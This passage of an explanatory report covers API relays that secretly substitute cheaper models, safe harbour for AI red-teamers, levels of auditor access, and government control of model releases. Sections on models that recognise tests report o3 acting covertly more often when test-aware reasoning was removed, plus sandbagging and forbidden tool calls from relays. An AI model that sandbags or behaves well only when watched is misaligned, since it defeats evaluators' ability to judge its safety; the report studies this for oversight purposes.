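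Restrictions therefore cannot explain the whole trade. They probably enlarge it, because people who would pay the official price join those looking for a bargain. The restrictions also leave Chinese customers with no official service to turn to when a relay cheats them.

### Testing what relays deliver

Zhang and colleagues, most of them at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany, published the first systematic test of these services in March 2026 and later revised the paper. They call the relays "shadow APIs". The term covers sellers that bypass regional restrictions, sell access on their own credentials and do not document where they send requests. It excludes legitimate resellers that disclose where requests go.

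The researchers looked for relays in other scientists' code. They started with papers that two major conferences, ICLR and ACL, had accepted in 2024. Of 2,113 papers with public code, 92 used a language model through an API, and the code for 21 of those 92 contained the address of at least one relay. The researchers then searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for other projects with the same addresses. They repeated the search with each new relay these projects revealed until they found no more. In total, they found 17 relays and 187 papers, 116 of which had passed peer review. Most of the papers' authors worked in places such as China where some of the models are restricted.

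The search that found the 187 papers started from known relays, so it finds more users of those relays and misses researchers who keep their code private. The count therefore does not measure how common relay use is across AI research. The 21 out of 92 is closer to a rate, but only for two conferences in one year.

The team chose three of the 17 relays to test, which it calls A, E and H. All three were popular with researchers, open to the public and sold models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. The team tested eight models at each relay, for a total of 24 endpoints (an endpoint is one model sold by one relay). Relay E offered several grades of service and openly described some as degraded or unstable, and the team picked only endpoints that the relay labelled as official. Qian and Tom's Hardware both mistakenly wrote that the team had audited all 17 relays.

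#### What a fingerprint test can prove

The researchers used a fingerprint test to find out which model was answering at each endpoint. The test sends a fixed set of questions, compares the answers with those of 60 known models, and picks the most similar model as the match. Eleven of the 24 endpoints (45.83%) matched a model other than the one advertised. Another three matched the right model, but their answers were unusually far from the official ones.

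The table shows six of the 11 failures, with each relay's price compared with the official price.

| Relay | Model on sale | Closest match | Relay's price |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model | Same |
| E | GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B | 29% lower |
| H | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model | 9% higher |
| H | DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat, which does not reason step by step | 20% lower |
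| H | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5, a larger model | 9% higher |
| A | Gemini-2.0-flash | Gemini-2.5-flash, a newer model | About seven times as high |

The first four rows look like cost-cutting by a seller. The last two are harder to explain that way, since a dishonest seller would gain little by sending customers a larger model than they ordered. Seven of the 11 failures matched another model from the same company, and such models can be difficult to tell apart.

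A match also shows only which model in the library is closest. The model offered as GPT-5 at relays A and E matched GLM-4-9B, yet it scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on a set of competition mathematics problems. Zhang and colleagues note that a model as small as GLM-4-9B should have done far worse. The relays may well have been using a different model, at least some of the time.

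The researchers checked the method on six endpoints they had built themselves: three honest ones that served the official model unchanged, and three dishonest ones that substituted another model. The method wrongly flagged the honest endpoints 3% of the time and missed 5% of the substitutions. At that false-alarm rate, 24 honest endpoints would produce fewer than one false alarm on average, so chance alone does not explain 11 failures. But a relay that adds its own instructions to every request might alter the real model's answers enough to fail the test, and none of the honest endpoints in the check did this.

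A failed fingerprint test can therefore support a suspicion that the model was substituted, but it does not prove which model answered or that the seller meant to deceive anyone. A pass proves even less, because the relay may change models the following day and a good enough imitation would also pass.

#### The fall on the medical test

The study's best-known result comes from MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. Google's Gemini-2.5-flash answered 83.82% of them correctly through the official API and about 37% through the three relays. Qian and Tom's Hardware present this gap as evidence of model substitution.

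The fingerprint test does not support them, because Gemini-2.5-flash passed it at all three relays. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the relays may have used the real model but switched off or cut back its reasoning, the text it generates to work through a problem before answering. This would save the relays money, because reasoning uses tokens, but the researchers could not confirm it. The three relays also agreed with the official answers at almost the same rate, between 49.57% and 49.65%. A shared supplier could explain this, but the data are not enough to establish that either.

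Whatever the cause, the customers paid for a model that answers five out of six questions correctly and got one that answers just over one in three correctly.

Many customers would not notice a substitution, because a weaker model can perform almost as well as the official one on some kinds of question. The researchers found that the official GPT-4o-mini scored 44.61% on a set of difficult science questions, while Qwen2.5-7B, its apparent replacement at relay H, scored 42.93%. On competition mathematics problems, GPT-4o-mini scored 14.44% and Qwen2.5-7B scored 3.33%.

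Paying more would not have protected him either. The researchers found no relation between a relay's price and how far its accuracy fell, though 24 endpoints are too few to rule one out.

### Twenty relays, tested twice

By late 2026 the models in the CISPA study were old. That November, Wu, Zhao and colleagues at Queen's University in Canada published *What the Middleman Delivers*, which tested 20 relays that sold GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. Ten of the relays charged less than the official price, nine charged about the same and one charged more.

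For each model, the team chose 25 questions that the real model usually answered correctly and that at least two of three cheaper models usually got wrong. It then asked each question five times through each relay and five times through the official API. It flagged any relay whose answers were clearly less accurate than the official API's.

Seven of the ten cheap relays had a flag for at least one model, compared with two of the other ten. If price made no difference, a gap at least this large would still occur about 7% of the time, which is above the usual 5% cutoff for statistical significance. A stricter way of counting flags lowered the 7% to 2%, but Wu and colleagues added that analysis after the main one had missed the cutoff, and they warn readers not to treat it as stronger evidence.

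The count of flagged relays also gives equal weight to very different failures. At one cheap relay, Claude Opus 5 answered 41% of the questions correctly, compared with 100% through the official API. At another, GPT-6 Astra scored 94%, compared with 99% through the official API.

A flag does not prove that a relay swapped the model. In an early trial, Claude Opus 5 answered 6 of 40 questions correctly when the prompt told it to refuse if it did not know the answer, and 20 of 40 after the researchers removed that instruction. A relay that adds its own instructions might lower the real model's score in the same way. One of the two flagged relays that charged the official price seemed to pass every request through software meant for a coding assistant, which may explain its poor results.

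The test would also miss some substitutions. The researchers tested how often they could detect answers from cheaper models mixed in with real ones. When a weak model replaced a quarter of the answers, they detected it every time. But when GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper OpenAI model, replaced a quarter of Astra's answers, they detected it only 4% of the time. When Luna replaced half the answers, they still missed about a fifth of the cases. A relay that the test didn't flag could still be sending some of its customers' questions to Luna.

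#### Relays change from week to week

The researchers repeated the test 11 to 18 days later on 35 of the original 36 combinations of relay and model. Five combinations had lost their flag and two had gained one. Six relays, five of them cheap, had a flag in both tests.

In the first round, one relay that charged the full price for GPT-6 Astra scored slightly better than the official API. In the second, it scored about 25 percentage points worse. The relay sometimes answered that the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature had not yet been awarded, and at other times answered the same question correctly, so part of the traffic may have gone to an older model. In other cases, large gaps between a relay and the official API disappeared in the second round.

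Some of the changes may be noise. Wu and colleagues did not retest the official API in the same way, so they cannot say how many flags would change if the relays stayed the same. Still, a customer who tests a relay once and then relies on it for months is taking a risk.

#### Disallowed actions and extra tokens

A tool call is a model's request for the customer's software to do something, such as search the web or run a program. In the first round, four relays returned a total of 30 tool calls, even though the researchers had explicitly forbidden them. One relay returned 24 of these, and the official APIs returned none.

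These tool calls did no harm because the researchers never ran them, and none appeared in the second round. But software that runs every tool call it receives would have let the relay, or whatever model was behind it, act on a customer's computer against his instructions. The researchers also checked 3,332 answers about code and software installation for malicious additions and confirmed none. Their requests were simple and harmless, so they would have missed a relay that attacks only in longer sessions or when a password appears.

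Billing problems were easier to measure. For identical requests, five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API did. For one short question, the official API reported 36 tokens and three relays reported about 4,400. The researchers could not tell whether the relays had added hidden instructions to each request or reported false numbers.

They could confirm at only one of the five relays that customers paid for the extra tokens, because the other four did not let them check the account balance in the same way. At that relay, input tokens made up about half of the charge for 188 requests to GPT-6 Astra. The relay charged its advertised price per token to the cent, but a customer who compared only advertised prices would have underestimated what it would cost to use.

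#### The market that neither study tested

Neither team tested Claude as Chinese customers buy it. Zhang and colleagues tested relays popular with Chinese researchers, but no Claude models. Wu and colleagues tested Claude, but they sent every request from the United States and chose only relays that had an English website, accepted credit cards or PayPal, and didn't demand a large deposit. These criteria exclude many of the sellers that Qian describes.

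The CISPA team picked three popular relays and tested them between September and December 2025. The Queen's team found its candidates through chatbots, online communities and web searches, and added more after a trial of cheap relays. The two studies show that buyers often get something different from the official service, but because neither sample was random, they do not show what share of all relays cheat.

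### When the buyer gets a different model

Some people who pay to get round a restriction never reach the restricted model. This accidentally gives the provider some protection, because somebody who hopes to use Claude Opus 5 to break into a company's network may receive a cheaper model that cannot do it, and may waste time before he realises. Anthropic can't rely on this, however, because a relay has a reason to give the real model to a demanding customer it wants to keep. The substitution also hurts harmless users, such as a student who only wants help with her code.

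The second consequence affects people who never use a relay. If a team tested Gemini-2.5-flash on medical questions through one of the three relays in the CISPA study, it would report that the model gets about 37% right, although the model scores 84% through Google. A hospital that read the team's paper might reject the model because of that result. Another laboratory could try to reproduce the result with an official account and fail, without knowing why.

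Relays can also distort safety research. Zhang and colleagues scored how harmful the models' answers to jailbreaks were on a scale from 0 to 1. In one test, Gemini-2.5-flash scored 0.90 through the official API and about 0.67 through the relays. A researcher using a relay would have concluded that the model was safer than it was. GPT-5-mini, however, scored higher through one relay (0.04) than through the official API (0.02).

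Nobody knows how many of the 187 papers contain wrong results. Zhang and colleagues did not rerun the experiments, and they withheld the titles because the papers' authors may have had no reason to suspect a problem at the time. For illustration, Zhang's team assumed that 30% of the papers needed new experiments and calculated that these would cost between $115,000 and $140,000, mostly for researchers' time.

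They advise researchers to use official access where possible, and otherwise to test a relay before and during a study and name it in the paper. But they accept that telling people not to use relays will achieve little while official access is expensive or unavailable. They suggest that providers offer academic prices, and that researchers in restricted countries work with co-authors elsewhere who can run the official tests. Both would reduce demand for relays while leaving regional restrictions in place.

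### Is an unreliable market a partial success?

A defender of restrictions could accept all of this evidence and still say that the restrictions work. They don't have to stop everyone, and a provider can be satisfied if they make unauthorized access more expensive and less reliable.

Suppose a relay pays $30 for a verified account and shares it among 20 customers. If the account lasts a month, the identity check costs each customer $1.50. If the provider closes such accounts after three days, the relay needs ten a month and the cost rises to $15 per customer. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why an identity check adds little to a relay's costs unless the provider also detects shared accounts quickly. Qian is too pessimistic if she means that a ban is useless when the account can be replaced within hours, since the relay has to pay for the replacement.

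Unreliability may matter more than cost, particularly to companies. A student whose relay closes can switch to another, but a firm that has built Claude into a product would lose its service without warning. Until then, the firm would be showing its customers' data to an operator it may not be able to identify. Anthropic's ownership rules are meant to stop Chinese-controlled companies from building Claude into their products, so Anthropic would get part of what it wants if these risks kept serious firms out of the grey market, even if hobbyists still used it.

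However, the buyers Qian describes pay about 85% less than Anthropic's official customers, so the checks have not made Claude expensive in China, even if they add to relays' costs. The poor quality is also partly due to customers being unable to see which model answers them, which lets sellers cheat. Zhang and colleagues compare this to the used-car market, where buyers who can't tell good cars from bad ones won't pay extra for good ones, so honest sellers lose out.

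Buyers are also learning to tell whether relays deliver the models they advertise. Zhang and colleagues report that new websites test for this, and that some sellers now display badges claiming that they have passed a check. Nobody has shown that these badges are trustworthy. If the tests improve, relays will find it harder to cheat, so restricted users will get the real model more easily.

The unreliability also harms ordinary users more than attackers. Someone who uses a relay casually, or relies on one for a scientific paper, may never find out that another model wrote the answers. A determined attacker can test several relays with questions that only the real model can answer, and keep the best. In the first round of the Queen's study, 11 of the 20 relays had no flag for either model, and three of those 11 were cheap.

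## The case for giving independent auditors deeper access

A researcher who wants to know whether Claude will help people write malware has to ask it for malware. Anthropic's classifiers receive the same request that an attacker would send, and she could lose her account for sending it.

Independent auditors object that a company like Anthropic both makes claims about the safety of its models and decides who may check those claims, what they may see and how long they have. Using a relay doesn't solve this, because the relay may supply a different model.

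Among auditors, researchers who test released models want protection from bans and lawsuits, and organisations that examine models before release want more access than customers get.

### Rules written against attackers

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) argued that the leading companies' terms of service prohibited outsiders from testing for most sensitive flaws. The companies wrote these terms to deter misuse, but made no general exception for people who break the rules to report what they find. Some researchers had lost their accounts without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal.

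According to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), the same group published an open letter in March 2024 that more than 350 researchers and advocates signed. In it, the group asked companies for a safe harbour, a promise not to punish good-faith researchers.

Longpre and colleagues divided this promise into two parts. Under a legal safe harbour, a company agrees not to sue researchers who follow its rules for reporting flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it also agrees not to suspend their accounts. A researcher needs both, because an automated system can close her account even if the company would never sue her.

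The technical part is harder to grant, because an attacker can also claim to be doing research. Longpre and colleagues suggested that companies let trusted universities or nonprofits decide which researchers get protected accounts. Alternatively, a company could keep its usual filters and bans but give suspended researchers a transparent way to appeal. Vouching by a university would serve much the same purpose as the checks in OpenAI's and Anthropic's trusted access programmes, but the company would no longer choose which researchers scrutinise it.

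That difference matters because companies already ran programmes for outside researchers. Longpre and colleagues thought the programmes favoured people with connections. They reported a strong impression that knowing an OpenAI employee helped applicants get in, while others might never hear back.

They also described researchers choosing milder problems to study because they were unsure what a company would tolerate, for instance testing text when images might have been more revealing. Some researchers shared their findings only with close contacts, so others could not reproduce them and the public learned of them late.

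Because these observations come from informal discussions among the paper's authors and their colleagues, they do not show how many researchers the rules deterred. The paper also cites dozens of published studies that found flaws in released models, so the rules did not stop this research altogether, but studies that nobody attempted are much harder to count.

### Who has a safe harbour now

American security researchers have had some protection since 2022, when the Department of Justice said it would no longer prosecute good-faith security research under the main federal anti-hacking law, as CyberScoop reported. The policy binds only prosecutors, so a company can still sue a researcher or close her account. It also does not clearly cover research into whether a chatbot encourages self-harm, which is a safety problem but not a security flaw in the usual sense.

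The companies' own promises had a similar gap in 2024. Meta and Anthropic protected research into traditional security problems, such as unauthorised account access, but not wider research into how their models behave. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, which sets out the same proposal as the paper, reports that they also reserved "final and sole discretion" over whether a researcher had acted in good faith, so a researcher could follow the policy and still not know whether it protected her.

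OpenAI went further, extending its safe harbour to "academic model safety research" after seeing an early draft of the proposal. By July 2024 it was using its bug bounty page to promise protection for research into model behaviour that followed its policy. The Knight First Amendment Institute still found the limits of this protection unclear. Cohere, a smaller developer, let people test its models by attacking them if they reported the flaws properly, but did not explicitly promise them legal protection.

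Stanford HAI's brief of February 2025 concluded that none of the seven major developers it covered offered comprehensive protection. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bug bounty programmes for other firms, tried to fill this gap with a standard promise that any of its customers can adopt (HackerOne, 2026). Customers that adopt it agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, take no legal action over it, waive some of their restrictive terms, and support the researcher if somebody else brings a claim over authorised work.

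HackerOne's guidance also advises the company and the researcher to decide together whether the work was in good faith, rather than leaving the decision to the company alone, and to turn to common best practice if they cannot agree. The company may not withdraw protection afterwards because it dislikes the result.

HackerOne's safe harbour for AI research covers only systems that the adopter owns or controls. If a hospital adopts it for a chatbot built on an OpenAI model, a researcher can test the chatbot for dangerous advice about doses without fear of action by the hospital. But the hospital cannot promise that OpenAI won't act against her if her questions break OpenAI's rules. Companies must also opt in to the AI safe harbour for each programme, whereas HackerOne's older safe harbour for ordinary security research applies by default. HackerOne lists Anthropic as a customer, but Anthropic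 may not have adopted the AI safe harbour.

In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) also opened a public Safety Bug Bounty for safety and abuse problems that do not count as security flaws. Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI's models misbehave and earn a reward* lists the programme's main subjects as risks from AI agents, leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information, and threats to accounts and the platform. A study of whether ChatGPT gives women worse career advice would not obviously fit. OpenAI's policy for assigning public reference numbers to security flaws excludes problems with a model's behaviour, so a jailbreak would not qualify for one.

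Trusted access programmes benefit few of the people the letter was meant to help. They lift restrictions on cybersecurity work, so they don't help someone who studies bias or medical advice.

### Three levels of access

A safe harbour lets a researcher ask a released model anything, but she sees only what a customer sees. For example, when she gets a refusal, she often can't tell whether it came from the model or a separate filter. She also can't test a model before its public release.

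Developers invite some organisations to test models before release, and government institutes do similar work. These testers' access varies by model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposed three levels of access so that companies and evaluators could at least describe their arrangements in the same terms. Each level combines access to the model with information about it and time to test it.

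| Level | What the evaluator can do | A question it can answer | A question it cannot answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | Question the model before release, with its filters off and its refusals removed, and read its written reasoning | Does the model give useful help with a cyberattack when someone asks for it? | Does it have a dangerous ability that none of the questions brought out? |
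| AL2, grey-box | Also fine-tune the model and see how likely it was to choose each word | Could a customer bring out a dangerous ability with further training? | Did the model recognise the test without writing that it had? |
| AL3, white-box | Also read and change the model's internal activity, and study its training data and the company's full test reports | Does the internal activity suggest that the model recognised the test? | Is the company taking risks with another model that it uses only internally? |

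Even AL1 gives an evaluator more than a customer gets. A developer can supply a "helpful-only" version of the model, which it has not trained to refuse requests. If this version fails at a task, the evaluator knows that the failure is not simply a refusal. She also learns which safeguards the developer uses and which sensitive topics were in the training data.

An evaluator can still try only a small share of the possible questions. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question dangerously once in 10,000 attempts. If she asks it 100 times, she will see nothing wrong about 99% of the time, and she would need about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the dangerous answer at least once. With AL2, she can ask once and read the probability of that answer, though she still has to think of the right question. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why Charnock and colleagues expect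 this access to make estimates more accurate.

Charnock and colleagues consider AL1 suitable for a minor update or a low-risk model, AL2 for a model significantly more capable than earlier ones, and AL3 for the largest jumps in capability or when the decision to release depends on the evaluation. They recommend at least 20 working days for AL1 and AL2, and more for AL3. Two outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, had less than a week.

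Charnock and colleagues think companies could offer AL2 today, because it is unlikely to create serious security risks and existing technical and legal safeguards can probably handle the remaining risks. Companies have already provided some of this access, including fine-tuning. AL3 is less proven. As of January 2026, they had found no public evidence that anyone outside a developer had tried white-box evaluation on a closed-weight model. The evidence that it finds more comes from open-weight models.

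### Why evaluators want to fine-tune

Evaluators ask to fine-tune models because safety training can hide an ability without removing it. If an evaluator trains a model on a few examples of a task and the model quickly becomes good at it, the model probably had most of the ability already.

Fine-tuning a model gives an auditor a better idea of the worst it could do. It also helps with sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test, because further training can bring out the performance it withheld.

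The result can be misleading, because fine-tuning can also teach the model something new. An evaluator who uses thousands of detailed examples may create the ability she was looking for. She can reduce this risk by using few examples, or by giving the same training to an older model and comparing the two.

Fine-tuning access is particularly relevant to auditors when a provider sells fine-tuning to customers, because a test of the original model then covers only one of the versions that people will use. Charnock and colleagues report that the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, recommends letting evaluators fine-tune any model that users can fine-tune.

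An evaluator at AL2 can choose the training examples. At AL3 she can also choose the loss function, the formula that scores the model's answers during training. She might reward the model for revealing what it knows about a subject instead of for imitating a set of answers.

### Models that recognise a test

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) argues that black-box tests are losing their value because models increasingly recognise them. Apollo, which specialises in detecting deception by AI models, wrote the paper with AVERI, an institute that promotes AI auditing.

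A model that would deceive its users and can tell a test from real use could behave well in every test and badly afterwards. Its test results would look like those of a safe model. More tests of the same kind would not help, because the model could recognise those too.

Sometimes a model writes in its reasoning that it seems to be in a test. Developers reported this for several models in 2026, including Anthropic's Opus 4.7, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Meta's Muse Spark. Apollo and OpenAI had already studied whether such thoughts affect behaviour. They edited the reasoning that o3, an older OpenAI model, writes before it acts, then measured how often it acted covertly.

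When researchers removed passages in which o3 referred to a possible test, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages in another comparison, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. The model behaved worse without these passages, as Apollo had feared.

This experiment supports giving evaluators more than ordinary access, since a customer cannot edit a model's reasoning. It does not show that evaluators need to see the model's internals. Apollo bases that claim on cases where a model seems to recognise a test but doesn't write that it has.

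Anthropic used probes to look for signs of test awareness that Mythos Preview did not express in writing. A probe is a simple program that reads a model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. To build one, researchers collect activations from prompts that look like tests and from similar prompts that look like real use, then find a pattern that separates them. They can then check whether activations from a new conversation fit the "test" pattern. Using probes and a tool that puts activations into words, Anthropic found unwritten signs of test awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for awareness expressed in writing. An auditor who could read only the written reasoning would have missed most of the test awareness Anthropic found.

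However, a probe can be wrong. It might respond to the artificial style that many test prompts share, even if the model has not concluded that it is being tested. And even if a model recognises a test, it may behave as it otherwise would.

Researchers can test whether an internal pattern affects a model's behaviour by steering, which means changing the activations while the model is running. When Anthropic suppressed the patterns linked to test awareness in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. This is the best evidence for Apollo's position, because it connects the internal pattern to what the model does. But Anthropic ran the experiment on its own models, and an outside auditor without access to the activations could not have repeated it.

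Apollo therefore wants evaluators to have access to at least the model's unedited reasoning, its activations, fine-tuning, and versions with fewer safeguards. If a company uses steering in its own tests, Apollo thinks outside evaluators should be able to use it too, though the company wouldn't necessarily have to share its tools. More generally, Apollo wants outside evaluators to have the same kinds of access as the company's own evaluators, unless the company can show that they don't need it.

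This last demand is the easiest to defend, because a company that says it needed white-box tests to judge its model can hardly say that outsiders can check that judgement without them. Apollo goes further and tells evaluators to assume that models are always aware of being tested and that this always affects black-box results, but its own figures do not establish that. Black-box tests can still show that a model has a dangerous ability, because a model that completes a difficult attack in a test can clearly do it. They are much weaker evidence that a model is safe.

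### Four levels of assurance

An auditor with full access to a model still needs to know that it is the one customers will use. Developers may keep changing a model in the weeks before release, so the public could get a different version from the one she thoroughly examined.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes a separate scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much other people can rely on an audit's conclusions.

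At AAL-1, auditors examine a particular system for a limited time and rely on much of what the company tells them without verifying it. Brundage and colleagues consider this the best current practice and recommend it as a starting point for all developers of the most advanced models. At AAL-2, auditors see more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements, and examine the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues propose this level as the near-term goal for the leading developers.

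An AAL-3 audit would leave fewer assumptions unchecked and cover more of the company's systems and procedures. At AAL-4, auditors would check continuously and could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important. Brundage and colleagues do not think anyone can carry out an audit at either level yet.

Auditors with lower levels of access have to take much of what a developer tells them on trust. In 2025, for example, METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, evaluated an OpenAI model, and OpenAI attested that its internal results did not contradict METR's findings. That statement was useful, but an auditor would need to see the internal results to verify it.

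An auditor can rank high on one scale and low on the other, for example by having white-box access to one model but knowing nothing about how the company guards its servers, whether it follows its safety policies, or what its staff do with models it never releases. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover all of these. They also want each report to state the conditions under which its conclusions hold and to expire when those conditions change, since an update can make a finding misleading within days.

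### Every auditor is another place to leak from

The information that makes an audit more reliable would also be valuable to a thief, and the risk of a leak grows with each auditor that receives it. A developer that gives it to ten organisations has to worry about ten more sets of employees, passwords and computers. To use invented figures, if each organisation had a 1% chance of a serious leak in a year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one would be almost 10%.

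In February 2023 Meta distributed LLaMA, then a new model, to approved outside researchers, and the full model soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) cites this as an example of accidental exposure. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert wrote the report for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, after workshops and consultations with 39 experts. Google supported the project.

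Deeper access puts more than the model weights at risk. Charnock and colleagues warn that the probabilities available at AL2 can reveal details of a model's design. An auditor's notes may list weaknesses in the safeguards, which would help an attacker who stole the notes. An auditor who works for several companies could unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another, and a dishonest auditor could use a version of the model that does not refuse requests to prepare an attack.

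Hurel and colleagues set out these dangers in a matrix. Its eight rows are kinds of access, from asking questions to using the company's computing infrastructure, and its columns are kinds of risk. The table below shows part of it.

| What the auditor can reach | Theft of the model | Tampering with the model | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | Medium | Not applicable | High | Low |
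| Model internals, read only | High | Not applicable | Medium | High |
| Model internals, with changes | Medium | High | High | Medium |
| Training data | Not applicable | Medium | Low | High |
| Results of earlier tests | Not applicable | Low | Medium | High |

Permission to change a model's internals, which includes fine-tuning, carries the most risk overall. An auditor who only reads the internals can't plant a hidden flaw in the model. But even the results of earlier tests rate "high" for accidental exposure, because they describe what the model can do and where its defences are weak.

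A "high" rating in the matrix means that an attack would be much harder without that kind of access, not that harm is likely. For example, asking questions rates "high" for bypassing safeguards because a jailbreak requires someone to put a question to the model. Every paying customer can do that, so an auditor with the same access adds very little danger. The matrix does not measure this added risk, which a company would need to know to decide whether to admit an auditor. Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative and say that some of the threats are hypothetical.

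#### Letting auditors look without taking a copy

Hurel and colleagues think that companies can manage most of these risks, and they match each one with safeguards. To guard against theft, they suggest that auditors work in a secure enclave, an isolated computing environment from which they cannot export the model. The company would log the auditors' sessions, vet their staff and require them to destroy data afterwards. It would also issue credentials that expire automatically, so that forgotten accounts do not stay open. Auditors who discovered a dangerous capability would have to tell the developer within an agreed number of hours. The proposed contract terms also include a safe harbour for good-faith research.

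In the LLaMA case, Meta gave researchers copies of the model, and nobody could take them back after the leak. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) describes an alternative, "de facto white-box" access, in which an auditor can run any analysis on the model without copying its parameters. Shevlane's proposal that researchers upload their tools to the developer works on the same principle. The leak is therefore a stronger argument against giving out copies of a model than against letting auditors examine its internals.

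Secure access is not yet simple to provide. Charnock and colleagues note that privacy-protecting tools need to become more efficient for very large models, and that some secure enclaves require everyone involved to be online at once. A company also has to spare staff to set up the environment and supervise the work, probably while it is preparing a release.

Deeper access could also expose the auditor's methods to the developer. Hurel and colleagues make the developer responsible for all the technical safeguards, and make the developer and auditor jointly responsible for most of the others. The developer would then run the computers on which the auditor works, and could learn from its logs which weaknesses she was looking for. It might fix only those weaknesses, or train the next model to pass her tests. The access arrangement therefore has to protect some of the auditor's secrets as well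 as the developer's.

The safeguards also favour large organisations. A three-person university group may have no vetted staff, secure offices or lawyers to negotiate a contract. Such a group would still depend on a safe harbour no matter how good the arrangements for AL3 became.

### What companies must provide, and what they have promised

The most detailed rules are in the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which sets out how developers can meet their duties under the EU AI Act. Companies that sign it commit to giving independent evaluators adequate access, information, time and resources for models that pose the most serious risks. The Code calls for "appropriate" access but does not specify what that means in practice.

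Charnock and colleagues match the Code's terms "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods to AL1, AL2 and AL3. They conclude that signatories have to offer at least AL1, including versions of the model with the fewest safeguards, but accept that others may read the Code differently. The Code is clearer about time. It treats at least 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations, several times what the evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had in 2025.

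Apollo wants the EU to issue guidelines on how deep outside evaluators' access should go. It points out that, under the Code, adequate access for a company's own evaluators already includes activations where appropriate. If the EU adopted Apollo's principle of equal access, outside evaluators would get access to activations too.

In 2025 Tlaie and Farrell considered on-site evaluation the best format but not yet feasible. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each pledged to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company. Working on site could solve some of the security problems, because the model and the documents never leave the building. An evaluator who is there for months could also notice what a week of testing would miss, such as a change made after the tests or a risky use of an unreleased model.

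Embedding evaluators in a company does not guarantee them deeper access or the freedom to publish. An embedded evaluator who could query a model but not read its activations would still have only AL1 access. If she needed the company's permission to publish, the public might see only favorable findings. Because the pledges are voluntary, the companies can also decide how to interpret them.

Illinois will require developers to have audits from 2028. How much an audit reveals will still depend on what the auditor may inspect and who chooses the auditor.

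### Paying for one's own audit

Auditors who depend on a company for access have a reason not to upset it. If they publish a damaging report, the company may not invite them to test its next model. If the company also pays them, they could lose that income. Brundage and colleagues observe that developers can substantially influence when an assessment takes place, what it covers and what the public learns from it.

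Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial ties to the companies they examine. They also propose standard contract terms, which would make it harder for a developer to shop around for a lenient auditor, and a waiting period for people who move between auditing and the industry. Auditors should also be free to choose their own tests instead of only confirming the company's. The main conflict of interest would remain as long as the company pays for the audit, so Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways to fund audits.

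Many supporters of deeper access stand to gain from it. Apollo says it works with all the leading AI companies on pre-release tests, and more thorough audits would give it more work to sell. Several of the people behind *Frontier AI Auditing* work for organisations that evaluate models. This doesn't make their arguments wrong, and Apollo also takes some risk by publicly asking its partners for more access than they now provide.

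A private auditor also cannot stop a company from releasing a model. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that audits need meaningful safety standards to measure companies against, and strong incentives for companies to meet them. Without these, a developer could give auditors everything they asked for and still release the model, whatever they found.

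## The case for letting governments decide who has access

Unlike an auditor, a government can force a company to withdraw a model, as the US government did in June 2026 with Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

A company doesn't bear most of the harm its models could do. If an attacker used Claude to shut down a power grid, most of the people left without electricity would not be Anthropic's customers. Anthropic also loses sales when it delays a release, and may lose them to a competitor that didn't wait.

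A government may also know things it can't tell the company, such as which foreign army is trying to get a model or how badly protected the government's own computers are. *Trump Administration Slaps Export Controls on Anthropic's Two Newest AI Models* (2026), an article on the conservative site RedState that relays other outlets' reporting, reports an argument of this kind made by an unnamed US official in June. The official said the models had to stay restricted until the government had strengthened its national-security systems, which could take several weeks. Anthropic could not have judged from outside when that work was done.

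Anthropic agrees that a government should be able to block an unsafe release, but it objects to how the US government used that power.

### Testing, licensing and export control

Under voluntary testing, a developer lets officials try a model before release but may release it even if they object. Under licensing, the developer needs the government's permission first. Export control is formally narrower than licensing, because the developer needs a licence only to supply foreigners. On 2 June 2026 President Trump ordered his officials to set up voluntary testing and disclaimed any licensing system. Ten days later his administration applied export control to Anthropic, which had much the same effect as refusing the company a licence.

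Trump's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026) introduced the term "covered frontier model" for a model with advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests to decide which models qualify. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify unless it was also good at hacking.

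A developer can ask whether its model qualifies and, if so, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". Officials can help the developer choose those partners. The order sets no waiting period before a public release. Trump also told the Department of Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate.

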